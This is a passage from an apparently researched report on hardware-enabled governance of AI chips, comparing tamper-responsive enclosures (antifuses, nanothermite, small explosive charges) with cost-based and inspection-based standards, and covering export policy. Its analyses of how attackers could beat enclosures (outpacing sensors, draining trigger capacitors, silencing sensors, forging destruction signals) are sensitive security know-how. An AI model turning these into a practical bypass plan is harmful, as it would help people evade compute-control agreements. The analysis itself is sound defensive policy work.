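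Antifuses would put the damage inside the chip's computing circuits. An antifuse is a connection that starts open and closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues propose spreading thousands or millions of them through the accelerator, wired so that closing one disables a circuit, such as one that does multiplication. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy. Chipmakers already use antifuses in write-once memory, and standard manufacturing processes can produce them. But they have to be part of the chip's design, so they can't be added to existing accelerators. The specific disabling circuits also still had to be designed at the time of the report.

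Whether the damage is permanent depends on how hard it is to repair. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated focused ion beam could quickly restore the antifuses, and they suggest burying them far below the chip's surface. Adding more antifuses can also make repair much slower. If a machine could find and repair one every second, which is generous to the attacker, 20 machines could restore 10,000 chips with 1,000 antifuses each in about six days. With a million antifuses in each chip, they would need almost 16 years. This assumes that every antifuse needs its own repair. If a few cuts could isolate a whole group of them, a million antifuses would give much less protection.

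Nanothermite is a reactive material that releases intense heat very quickly. A manufacturer would add it while packaging the chip, and a small electrical pulse would ignite it. Because it requires no change to the chip's circuits, a manufacturer could adopt it late in the design process, though adding it to finished accelerators would be harder. Petrie and colleagues also think it would leave no doubt that the chip was destroyed and would make it harder for a rival to copy the design from the remains. However, the material complicates manufacturing and could be unsafe in a badly designed device. Petrie and Aarne call the approach "more experimental" than the others.

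Physical destruction has been tested on real accelerators at least once. In the conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Mehmet (2025) reported eight trials of small commercial explosives on Nvidia P100 chips. Four trials destroyed the chip, a fifth knocked it loose from its board, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk describes the method as reliable when properly arranged and suitable for immediate use in secure facilities. The trials show that a modest charge can destroy a chip beyond repair, but the result varies greatly with the arrangement, and a mechanism that sometimes fails to destroy the chip does not meet the strict requirement.

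Licensed specialists carried out the trials under permits. The method could in principle be fitted to existing hardware, since it changes the parts around the chip and not the chip itself. But a usable product would still need two things that Mehmet leaves for later work: a connection between the charge and a tamper sensor, and a container safe enough for people to ship and handle without special training.

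### A race against the attacker

The enclosure works only if the device finishes before the attacker does:

*t*(sense) + *t*(decide) + *t*(destroy) < *t*(attack)

The attacker's time runs from when his intrusion first changes a measurement to when he disables the trigger. He could disable it without reaching the accelerator, by cutting the wire between the alarm and the capacitors or by draining the capacitors.

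The time an attacker's drill or probe takes to get from the cover to the trigger is the distance between them divided by the tool's speed. A tool moving at 1 millimetre per second crosses a 5-millimetre gap in five seconds, while one moving at 100 millimetres per second crosses it in a twentieth of a second.

Sensing times range from about a millisecond to several seconds. Petrie and Aarne put active sensing, in which powered circuits continually check the enclosure, at around a millisecond. Garb and colleagues needed 390 microseconds to measure one point of their mesh and 50 milliseconds to scan all 128, so a drill that breaks through a point just after it is scanned can go unnoticed for up to 50 milliseconds. Staat and colleagues' radio prototype, which they had not tried to make fast, took 250 milliseconds per reading with a laboratory instrument and 700 with cheap transceivers. It averaged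 ten readings, so each check took 2.5 or 7 seconds.

The table below shows how far each tool would travel before the accelerator is destroyed. The calculation adds an assumed 10 milliseconds for decision and destruction together. The two seconds used for the PUF is also an assumption, because Petrie and Aarne say only that generating the key might take seconds.

| Sensing method | Time to notice | Travel at 1 mm per second | Travel at 100 mm per second |
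|---|---|---|---|
| Fast active sensing | 1 ms | 0.01 mm | 1.1 mm |
| Full scan of a capacitive mesh | 50 ms | 0.06 mm | 6 mm |
| Key from a PUF cover | 2 s | 2 mm | 201 mm |
| Radio, laboratory instrument | 2.5 s | 2.5 mm | 251 mm |
| Radio, cheap transceivers | 7 s | 7 mm | 701 mm |

With a 5-millimetre gap, fast active sensing detects both the slow and the fast tool well before they cross it. The full mesh scan detects the slow tool with plenty of time to spare but is slightly too late for the fast one, which a designer could fix by widening the gap slightly or scanning faster. The PUF and the better radio detect only the slow tool in time, and the cheap radio detects neither in time. The comparison is too favourable to both radios, because in the empty box a needle had to go about 10 millimetres deep before it had a noticeable effect.

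The figure for the PUF is also optimistic, because it assumes that the device keeps measuring the cover. A device that derives its key only at start-up can't detect a hole made an hour later. It already holds the key and keeps running until the next restart, and by then the attacker may have disabled everything he needs to. A PUF can therefore supplement active sensing but can't replace it, which is why Maringer and Hiller's foil includes a separate, faster mechanism to detect tampering while the device is running.

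The designer has to rely on duplication to protect the trigger against a laser, a strong electromagnetic pulse or a sudden loss of power, because all of these can reach it almost instantly and distance offers no protection. If each section of the chip has its own capacitors and can receive the alarm from several sensors, a well-aimed pulse that disables one section leaves the others working. Petrie and Aarne also recommend putting a small enclosure around the chip inside a larger one around the board. The outer enclosure makes it hard to position a focused ion beam or similar instrument, and an attacker who gets through it still has to get through the inner one, which has its own sensors.

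### Why erasing the keys is not enough

Certified security modules, such as those that protect banks' cryptographic keys, erase the keys when they detect tampering. This is the right response to a thief who wants the keys, but the overt adversary wants the accelerator's computing power, which erasing a key does not remove.

Designers could try to make the ability to compute depend on a secret, such as a key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware, but Petrie and Aarne's example of the leaked copy applies even if every chip has its own key. Suppose 10,000 accelerators store the same firmware, encrypted with a different key on each. Even if tampering erases every key, one unencrypted copy of the firmware is enough to revive all the chips. The attacker would still have to get each chip to accept the copy, but he could work without a time limit on an opened device whose tamper response had already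 been triggered.

Petrie and Aarne mention tuned coefficients, the settings an accelerator needs to run properly, as an alternative to firmware. If these differed from chip to chip, a leaked set would be of little use on another chip. But the manufacturer must have a procedure for finding the settings, and an attacker who obtained it could tune the chips himself, so the procedure would again be a secret that works for the whole fleet.

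A PUF key does not remove this weakness, and an attacker could also read the key while the device is running. To use the key, the device has to pass it along wires and hold it in registers, where it could be read with a needle or laser. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, which would avoid reusing one, but the device still needs the same key every time it decrypts stored data. Petrie and Aarne prefer an enclosure that prevents anyone from reaching those wires without first ruining the cover.

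An attacker with 10,000 permanently disabled chips would have to repair each one separately, whereas he could restore 10,000 erased chips with one file. Erasure is still worth doing as well, because memory next to a disabled accelerator may hold a valuable model.

### Staying alert without mains power

A conventional mesh needs power from the moment the device leaves the factory, including during shipping and storage. Staat and colleagues conclude that even a brief loss of power has to count as tampering, because someone may have altered the monitor while it was off.

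A battery is the obvious way to power the enclosure. A battery inside the enclosure is safe from interference, but nobody can replace it without setting off the alarm, so its life limits the life of the accelerator. A battery outside is easy to replace and takes up no protected space, but an attacker can disconnect it. Petrie and colleagues accept an external battery if losing its power triggers the tamper response. Garb and colleagues give the shorter life of battery-backed enclosures as a main reason for developing PUF covers.

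The battery's size depends on what it powers and for how long. A sensor that used one thousandth of a watt would need about 26 watt-hours over three years, roughly the energy in two smartphone batteries. But an accelerator in a data centre is on mains power for most of its life, so the battery might only have to cover eight weeks of shipping and storage, which would take little more than 1 watt-hour. A radio monitor that used a hundred times as much power would need over 130 watt-hours for the same period, which favours using a simple mesh during the journey.

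*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* also suggests supplying power during shipment, as hauliers do for refrigerated goods. This would allow a smaller battery, but every lorry, warehouse and customs shed on the route would need a reliable supply, and a delay at a border could outlast the battery. It also does not help if the owner later stores or sells the device.

With the memo's third option, a fail-safe that destroys the chip when the power fails, an attacker gains nothing by draining the battery. Destroying the chip still takes energy, and capacitors slowly lose their charge, so the device has to act while enough is left to close the antifuses or ignite the nanothermite. But if it acts too soon, an ordinary power cut could destroy every accelerator in a building. A small battery that bridges short interruptions would reduce that risk.

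PUF covers need no power to protect secrets in a device that is switched off, because the key does not exist until the device starts and measures an intact cover. They do not protect the accelerator. Opening an unpowered device loses the key, but the attacker can still remove a working chip without setting off the mechanism meant to destroy it. The device could check its cover at the next start and destroy itself if it found a hole, but by then the attacker would have disconnected the trigger. A PUF can therefore replace the battery where the aim is to keep a secret, but the strict requirement that a bypass destroys the chip still needs a power source or a mechanism that fires when the power fails.

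## The case for a lower standard: costly or detectable tampering

Under the strict requirement, a bypass counts as a failure even if it is very expensive and inspectors discover it a week later. Some researchers doubt that anyone can build a device that meets this standard, and others think a lower standard could be enough for governments. Both views appear in the later work of the group that proposed flexHEG.

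### How the flexHEG proposal changed

The 2024 memo required that no bypass be technically viable unless the attempt ruined the device. In August of that year, Petrie and colleagues mentioned making bypass costly only as an easier fallback goal. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had made it the goal. They wrote that a flexHEG system does not have to withstand every possible attack, only to be secure enough that circumvention costs more than it is worth "for most actors in most circumstances". They also concluded from the public literature that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but found it difficult to estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

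Petrie and colleagues explain the change in an appendix to their 2025 report. Dalrymple originally envisioned a device free of software bugs and "impervious to physical tampering". Such a device could apply the rules by itself, so it would never have to report to an authority. The four, including Dalrymple, came to believe that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

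One obstacle is that a chip cannot detect everything the rules cover, such as a user's intentions, so some information has to go to people who can judge it. Another is that the original vision depends on the check, the update process and the physical protection all being almost flawless, and Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify such confidence in them before the technology was in wide use. This objection applies even to a device that meets the strict requirement, because governments would have no track record to show that it does. Early versions would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each device's owner and location. This would give up much of the privacy that was one reason for wanting such strong hardware.

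The change is uneven, because the report's main text still requires enclosures that resist "even highly-motivated nation states". The two positions are compatible if the strict requirement is the aim for a mature technology and early versions can meet a lower standard. The early versions the report sketches rely heavily on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. An intrusion would make the device erase the memory it needs to start, but would not destroy the accelerator.

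Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the conditions under which governments could do without a register. Every device would have to be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself beyond repair when attacked. The check would have to block every violation, so that there was never anything to punish. And nobody could be worried about chips that have no check. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions might eventually hold but are very unlikely to when governments first rely seriously on the technology.

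Another reason to accept a lower standard is that it could be met sooner. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. Ansari estimates that the most important on-chip mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Seals and cameras could be in place long before then. Petrie and colleagues concede that inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work might make flexHEG unnecessary, if the main states trusted one another enough that verification need not be extremely secure or private.

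### Making a bypass cost more than it gains

Under a cost standard, the designer accepts that someone can break the protection and tries to make each unlocked chip too expensive to be worth having. Suppose an attacker wants *N* working chips without the check. He spends a fixed amount *F* on research, equipment and practice. Each attempt costs *m* in labour and machine time and succeeds with probability *s*. Each failure ruins a chip that costs *P* to replace.

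To unlock *N* chips, he needs about *N*/*s* attempts, at a cost of *Nm*/*s*. A share 1 − *s* of those attempts fail, which ruins chips worth *N*(1 − *s*)*P*/*s*. Adding *F* and dividing everything by *N* gives the cost per unlocked chip:

*F*/*N* + [*m* + (1 − *s*)*P*]/*s*

The formula leaves out the price of the chip he ends up with, which he would have had to pay anyway.

The real values are unknown, so this example uses illustrative ones: a fixed cost *F* of $1 billion, a cost of $5,000 per attempt, a success rate of 0.5, and a chip price of $30,000. The bracketed part of the formula is $5,000 + $15,000 = $20,000, and dividing by the success rate gives $40,000. The fixed cost per chip depends on how many chips the attacker unlocks.

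| Chips unlocked | Fixed cost per chip | Attempts and ruined chips, per chip | Total per chip | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $1,040,000 | $1.04 billion |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 | $41 billion |

Ansari proposes that circumvention should cost commercial firms and non-state groups more than compliance. A company would hardly spend $140,000 to avoid a licence fee on a $30,000 chip. Petrie's clandestine project, with a $1 billion budget, could not afford to bypass the protection on 10,000 chips either. But if the research cost half as much, the total would fall to $900 million, which the project could pay. Nobody has measured the research cost, so a protection that looks adequate on paper can fail because that estimate is wrong.

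Scale favours the attacker because the fixed cost is the same however many chips he unlocks. At a million chips, he pays less than a third as much per chip as at 10,000. Scale probably helps him more than the table shows, since people get better at a procedure with practice. If practice raised the success rate to 90% and cut the cost of an attempt to $2,000, he would pay about $6,600 per chip at a million chips.

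A designer can also do the most good by lowering the attacker's success rate. Cutting it from 50% to 10% would raise the expected cost per unlocked chip from $40,000 to $320,000, whereas doubling the cost of an attempt would raise it only to $50,000. Destroying the chip when an attempt fails is useful even if the designer has given up on the strict requirement, because ruined chips account for three quarters of the $40,000. If a failed attempt left the chip fit for another try, the attacker would pay only for the attempts, or $10,000 per unlocked chip.

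These figures only apply to attacks that the attacker has to repeat on every chip. With a firmware flaw that unlocks every chip, *m* is close to zero and *s* is close to one, so only *F*/*N* remains. If such a flaw cost $10 million to find, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $1,000 each, however good the enclosure was. The fixed cost may also fall over time, because a group that works out a physical attack can sell or leak the method, and the next group does not have to repeat the research.

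The cost standard also requires some idea of what the attacker would gain. For a company, that may be a fee or a few months' lead over a competitor, which an analyst can estimate. It is much harder to estimate what a state would pay for computing power it believes could decide a military rivalry. With the illustrative inputs, any government that valued 10,000 unrestricted chips at more than $1.4 billion would find it worthwhile to attack them chip by chip, which Ansari considers economically implausible.

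### When one chip is enough

The number of chips an attacker needs to compromise depends on the attacker's goal. According to Aarne and Petrie, evading rules on the development of AI models would take many compromised chips. A few could be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or running a model, though only on a small scale. Taking a powerful model out of the protected system might require only one.

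A thief who compromises one chip cannot spread the fixed cost over many chips, but he may need to spend much less because his method doesn't have to be fast or reliable enough for repeated use. Suppose he spends $20 million on research and $1 million on each attempt, and succeeds one time in five. His expected cost is about $25 million, of which ruined chips account for only $120,000. If the model cost $500 million to train, stealing it is far cheaper than training it. Losing $30,000 chips would not deter him, although a device that erased the model's weights as soon as he tampered with it might still stop him.

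A single compromised device can also make the devices it communicates with less secure. In one network protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, each device encrypts its outgoing data with one key and shares that key with every intended recipient. This is efficient when one chip sends the same data to many others. But an attacker who extracts the keys from one recipient can read everything its senders encrypt with those keys, and can forge messages that appear to come from those senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent, using a private key that they never share. This would expose forgeries but would not prevent eavesdropping.

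Where confidentiality is at stake, the designer therefore has to compare the cost of the first successful attack, rather than the cost per chip, with the value of everything an attacker could learn from that one chip.

### Seals, cameras and nuclear safeguards

Another alternative to the strict requirement is to ensure that tampering is detected, even if it succeeds. Ansari considers this the right standard for states and takes it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state's attack on its own chips should leave evidence that others can find later by inspecting the devices, cutting sample chips open or comparing stocks with a register. The state then has to weigh the benefit of cheating against the risk of exposure.

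The IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Ansari matches several of these methods with equivalents for chips. A chip register would correspond to the accounts of nuclear material, and measuring a data centre's electricity use would correspond to environmental sampling. A register is feasible partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023.

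Ansari also lists differences that weaken the comparison. Nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors at a border can pick up, but chips do not. Governments took decades to build the nuclear regime, which still has gaps, and they may have less time with AI. A stolen model can be copied, unlike uranium. Accounting can reveal missing nuclear material but not tampering with a chip, because a chip whose check has been removed can stay in its rack and still be counted. Inspectors therefore have to examine the chips themselves.

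Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about inspections. They assume that the cheaters are well-resourced states, and still conclude that physical access to data centres can often replace technical mechanisms that are not ready. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. They could also do part of the check's job. One proposal is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could verify this arrangement from the hardware, without seeing the owner's code.

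Ansari classes physical inspection of data centres as possible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. He also cites work by Miles Brundage and colleagues that defines levels of assurance in AI auditing. They judge the highest level, which is meant to catch active deception and includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, not yet feasible.

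The devices need some feature that shows an inspector what happened between visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras of the kind that monitor nuclear materials. Data centres usually have cameras already, and a tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or destructive mechanism, so designers could finish one sooner. Seals alone are weak protection, however. Petrie and Aarne note that Cold War seals can apparently be broken, citing *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices* by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco. They argue that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing would still be difficult, and that designers can combine several kinds of seal and barrier.

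Aarne and Petrie add measures that make it harder to tamper between visits. A device could log every time it loses power, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. A trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras, positioned so as not to reveal what the cluster is computing. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, since a supposedly broken chip is an obvious candidate for secret experiments. They also propose that each accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. An attacker would have to defeat the seal and account for the power log, the camera footage and the missing signal.

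### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to examine every device. If a share *f* of the chips has been altered and inspectors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The size of the fleet hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. But if only 0.01% of the chips are altered, the chance falls to about 3%, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

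This assumes that an inspector recognises every altered chip he examines, but seals are weak, so he may miss some. If he recognises an altered chip with probability *d*, *fd* replaces *f* in the formula. The table shows the chance that 300 checks expose at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Inspector recognises all of them | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
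| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If an expert can open and reclose a seal without a trace nine times out of ten, inspectors can detect only about a tenth of the altered chips. They can compensate with about ten times as many checks, but only if the seal's failures are independent from chip to chip. If the attacker has a method that never leaves a trace, the chance of detection, *d*, is zero and no number of inspections will help.

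Combining the two standards gives more protection than either alone, because inspections work best against attackers who need many chips, while a fixed cost of attack is highest per chip for those who need few. If a state secretly unlocks 10,000 of its million chips, it has altered 1% of them, and 300 good inspections would probably catch it. If it unlocks only 100, it will probably escape detection, but an attack with a fixed cost of $1 billion would cost it more than $10 million per chip. The combination still protects poorly against an attacker who needs only a few chips and can open them cheaply, like the thief of model weights.

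Repeating the inspections also helps. With 300 random checks every month, the chance of finding an alteration that affects 0.01% of the chips rises to about 30% over a year, if the altered chips stay in the fleet. But the attacker may have finished what they were doing by then.

Sampling also works at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one in every thousand finished devices. Testers would try to trigger the self-disablement mechanism and image some of the chips in detail to compare them with the approved design. Because inspectors would test a fixed share of output, the chance of sampling a compromised device depends on the number of compromised devices, not their share of output. At one test per thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000 would be tested. The chance is above 99.99% for a batch of 10,000, but under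 10% for a batch of 100. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute devices among customers at random, so that whoever planted a compromised batch could not arrange to buy it.

The odds of detection may be better than these calculations imply, because others besides inspectors are looking. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for secret data centres, front companies and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Their nuclear example is a suspected reactor in Syria that the country had not declared to the IAEA. Intelligence work found the site, and Israel bombed it in 2007 in Operation Outside the Box. That response suggests that much may depend on what governments do with the evidence.

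### Attackers whom evidence does not stop

Evidence of tampering does not deter attackers who don't fear discovery, and the strict requirement is meant to stop them. A state that has decided to abandon an agreement can refuse entry to inspectors, break the seals on camera and start training. North Korea, for example, expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Other governments had more than three years to respond and did not prevent the test. With AI, they could have much less time, because the accelerators are already installed and running.

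Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect verification, arguing that unannounced inspections made cheating more costly. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

An overt attacker can also prepare in secret. If a state with a million accelerators practises on 100 of them, or 0.01% of its stock, 300 inspections have about a 3% chance of exposing the work. Once the method is reliable, the state can openly abandon the agreement and use it on the rest of its chips. It has already paid the fixed cost, and each further chip costs $40,000 with the illustrative inputs, or less if practice has improved the success rate. Cost and inspection provide some protection during the preparation, but neither prevents the state from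 then tampering with the remaining chips.

The remaining benefit is delay. If the state needs ten hours per attempt, has 100 workstations and succeeds half the time, it will take about 12 weeks to unlock its first 10,000 chips. That may give other governments enough time to impose sanctions, restart their own projects or threaten force, but it may not, especially if 10,000 chips are enough for the state's purpose.

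How much delay is enough depends on what the parties think they could win. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement is stable under three conditions. Rapid detection must keep a defector's chance of winning the AI race to 75% or less, the parties must believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they must regard winning as no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power.

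A rough calculation shows why these limits go together. Suppose the balance of power is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. For a state with a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the state is nearly indifferent between complying and defecting. If slow detection raised its chance of winning to 95%, defecting would be worth about 1.28, and the agreement would probably collapse. A lower standard can therefore support a treaty, but only among states that see the race as dangerous and its prize as modest. Someone who thinks the winner would gain permanent dominance will not accept a value as low as 1.5 for winning.

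Inspection also does not help with stolen or smuggled chips. A register may show that 10,000 accelerators are missing, but inspectors cannot include them in the sample they check. Unless tampering destroys the chip, only the cost of the bypass deters the new owner from attempting it.

Petrie and Aarne accept much of this. They lower the standard for the system as a whole, but for promises about future use they still want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator.

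## The case against permanent disablement

A self-destruct mechanism ruins the accelerator whether an attacker, a fault or a saboteur sets it off. The objections to it therefore apply even to a device that no attacker can defeat. Stronger protection can make some of the problems worse, because a more sensitive trigger detects more attacks but also destroys more chips by mistake.

### Destroying chips by mistake

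Suppose an operator owns 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of destroying itself by mistake, the operator loses about 10 chips a year, a minor expense of $300,000. At 1 in 100, it loses about 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million, or 1% of the fleet's purchase price. These rates are illustrative. A training run on 16,000 chips, as many as Meta used for Llama 3, would lose a chip every seven or eight months at the lower rate and every two or three days at the higher one.

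These averages hide the worst case, in which many devices fail together. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cooling failure that sets off every device in the fleet. The average loss is still 10 chips a year, but if the failure happened, the operator would lose all 100,000 chips at once. That might bankrupt an operator that could easily absorb the loss of 10 chips every year.

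Frequent false alarms would also help a covert adversary. If about 1,000 chips destroy themselves in a normal year, the total will often vary by 30 through chance. An owner who ruined 30 chips while practising an attack could report them as false alarms, and the total would look normal. If the normal total were 10, the same 30 chips would quadruple it. Inspectors could detect this by examining every dead chip, but at 1,000 a year they would have to examine about 20 a week.

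Showing that a device is reliable enough would take a long time. If testers see no false alarms, they need about 300 device-years of operation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 per 100 devices a year. For a rate below 1 per 10,000, they need about 30,000 device-years, such as 10,000 devices running for three years. The ten-day server test by Staat and colleagues is too short to rule out even several false alarms a month.

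### Making several sensors agree

Requiring several sensors to agree cuts false alarms sharply but lets more attacks through. The table is for a hypothetical device with three independent sensors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per year and a 90% chance of detecting an attack. The device keeps a record of each alarm for a year.

| Alarms needed to destroy the chip | Chips lost by mistake per year, out of 100,000 | Attacks missed | Attacks missed if the attacker first silences one sensor |
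|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2,970 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Any two | 30 | 2.8% | 19% |
| All three | 0.1 | 27% | 100% |

Requiring two alarms instead of one saves 2,940 chips a year. But if every missed attack succeeded, an overt adversary who attacked 10,000 chips would get about 280 working chips instead of 10, or 1,900 if he could silence a sensor first.

A shorter memory would reduce false alarms further, since two unrelated faults rarely happen within the same hour. But an attacker could then disable one sensor, wait an hour and start on the next.

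Voting also does little about faults that affect all the sensors at once. If one false alarm in ten had a cause, such as overheating, that set off all three sensors, the operator would lose about 100 chips a year even under the strictest voting rule. Designers can reduce this risk by combining sensors that respond to different things, such as a mesh and a light detector, though a hard knock during shipping might still disturb both.

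### Locking first and destroying later

A device could lock the accelerator for inspection when a signal is weak or ambiguous, and destroy it only when there is clear evidence of entry. With 1,000 false alarms a year and a week to clear each one, about 19 of the 100,000 chips would be out of service at any time. That is much cheaper than replacing 1,000 chips.

This arrangement can still meet the strict requirement, but only if the destructive mechanism stays armed while the chip is locked and the threshold for destruction is low enough to catch every useful attack. A lock therefore does not help where attacks and normal use produce overlapping signals. It helps most with signals that are suspicious but could not yet be a successful attack.

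A lock that does not destroy the chip when someone tampers with it usually fails to meet the strict requirement. The exception would be a lock that nobody could ever defeat. Petrie's proposed off-switch tries to approach this with thousands of small circuits inside the chip, each of which checks a licence and controls an essential piece of the chip's logic. An attacker would have to alter many of them without damaging the chip.

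Another drawback of reversible locks is that someone must decide when to unlock them. This brings back the inspectors that the original flexHEG proposal was meant to avoid, and it gives power over the chip's owner to whoever controls the unlocking.

### Sabotage through the trigger

If an attacker could forge the signal that destroys the chips, the owner of 100,000 of them could lose $3 billion of equipment in seconds and might wait months for replacements. An ordinary cyberattack may stop a data centre's work for days, but it usually leaves the hardware intact. Sending the forged signal would require no explosives or access to the building, because the manufacturer would already have built the means of destruction into every chip. In a crisis, a government that could forge the signal would also have a reason to use it early, before its rival could repair the flaw.

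The obvious reply is to leave out any such signal, as in the self-contained tamper response that Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. This fully satisfies the strict requirement, which is that the device react to tampering, not that anyone be able to destroy it remotely. A saboteur who has to open each enclosure by hand gains little from the mechanism, since he could do similar damage by smashing the hardware.

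A trigger that responds only to local conditions is still vulnerable to remote attack if someone can change those conditions remotely. A hacker who took over a building's control system could turn off the cooling and set off a temperature sensor in every server. A cloud customer might be able to cause rapid temperature swings by switching a workload on and off. With a fail-safe that destroys the chip when power runs out, an attack on an electricity substation could destroy the accelerators if the outage outlasted the batteries.

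Designers can avoid much of this by limiting which conditions trigger destruction. Overheating could switch the device off instead. Extreme cold is a better sign of tampering, because an attacker can chill a chip to temperatures that no data centre's cooling system could produce. Power loss is harder to handle, because a device that meets the strict requirement cannot ignore it. A larger battery gives the owner more time to restore power, but a long enough outage would still destroy the chips.

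A backdoor could also add a remote trigger to a design that is supposed to have none, so the buyer has to trust everyone who designed and made the chip, including companies that answer to a foreign government.

### Chips that another government can stop

Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, rejects such mechanisms altogether. In August 2025, its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post describes a built-in control as a single point of failure, whereas the usual practice is to layer several safeguards so that no one flaw can shut down a system. It says such a control would help hackers, damage trust in American technology, and be a "permanent flaw beyond user control". It compares the arrangement to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

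Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, as proof that built-in access creates weaknesses for others to exploit. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys from an escrow system. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that a message carried the data the government needed. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, users could find false data that passed. For flexHEG, the episode illustrates the risk of owners bypassing a check at least as much as the risk of outsiders abusing it.

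Nvidia's argument is strongest against a switch that someone can operate remotely and in secret, and applies less well to a disclosed mechanism that reacts only to a breach of its own enclosure. But flexHEG also includes licences, which do resemble the dealer's remote control. If 100,000 chips need a new licence every three months and the renewal dates are evenly spread, an authority that stopped issuing licences would shut down about 1,100 chips a day. This would not destroy any chips, and the quality of the tamper response would make no difference.

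Buyers have already reacted to the possibility of such control. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the Chinese internet regulator accused Nvidia of building kill switches and extensive tracking into the H20, a version of its H100 chip modified for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, regulators summoned Nvidia executives about the H20 the week before the company published its denial in English and Chinese. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to publish the denial, which was partly meant for a worried market, but the worry is still real. If suspicion alone can bring a summons, an openly installed off-switch would probably meet more resistance.

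China also has its own reasons to favour domestic chips, so its reaction is weak evidence of what other buyers would do. But if any buyers did switch to chips without a check, the strict requirement would no longer protect anyone from what those buyers computed.

Nvidia does accept some control over its customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during US government inspections and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia had defended optional, user-controlled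 software in 2025 and is now making monitoring compulsory for some customers, but monitoring a chip's location does not stop it from computing.

### The US Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have similarly distinguished between locating chips and disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

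Under his text, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Regular site audits or statements from a trusted American company could be enough, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The chip could also exchange signals with a server at a known location, and the time a reply takes would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Commerce Department could require companies to report signs of tampering, but the text does not require the chip to react to tampering.

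The act explicitly does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It would therefore not create anything close to flexHEG.

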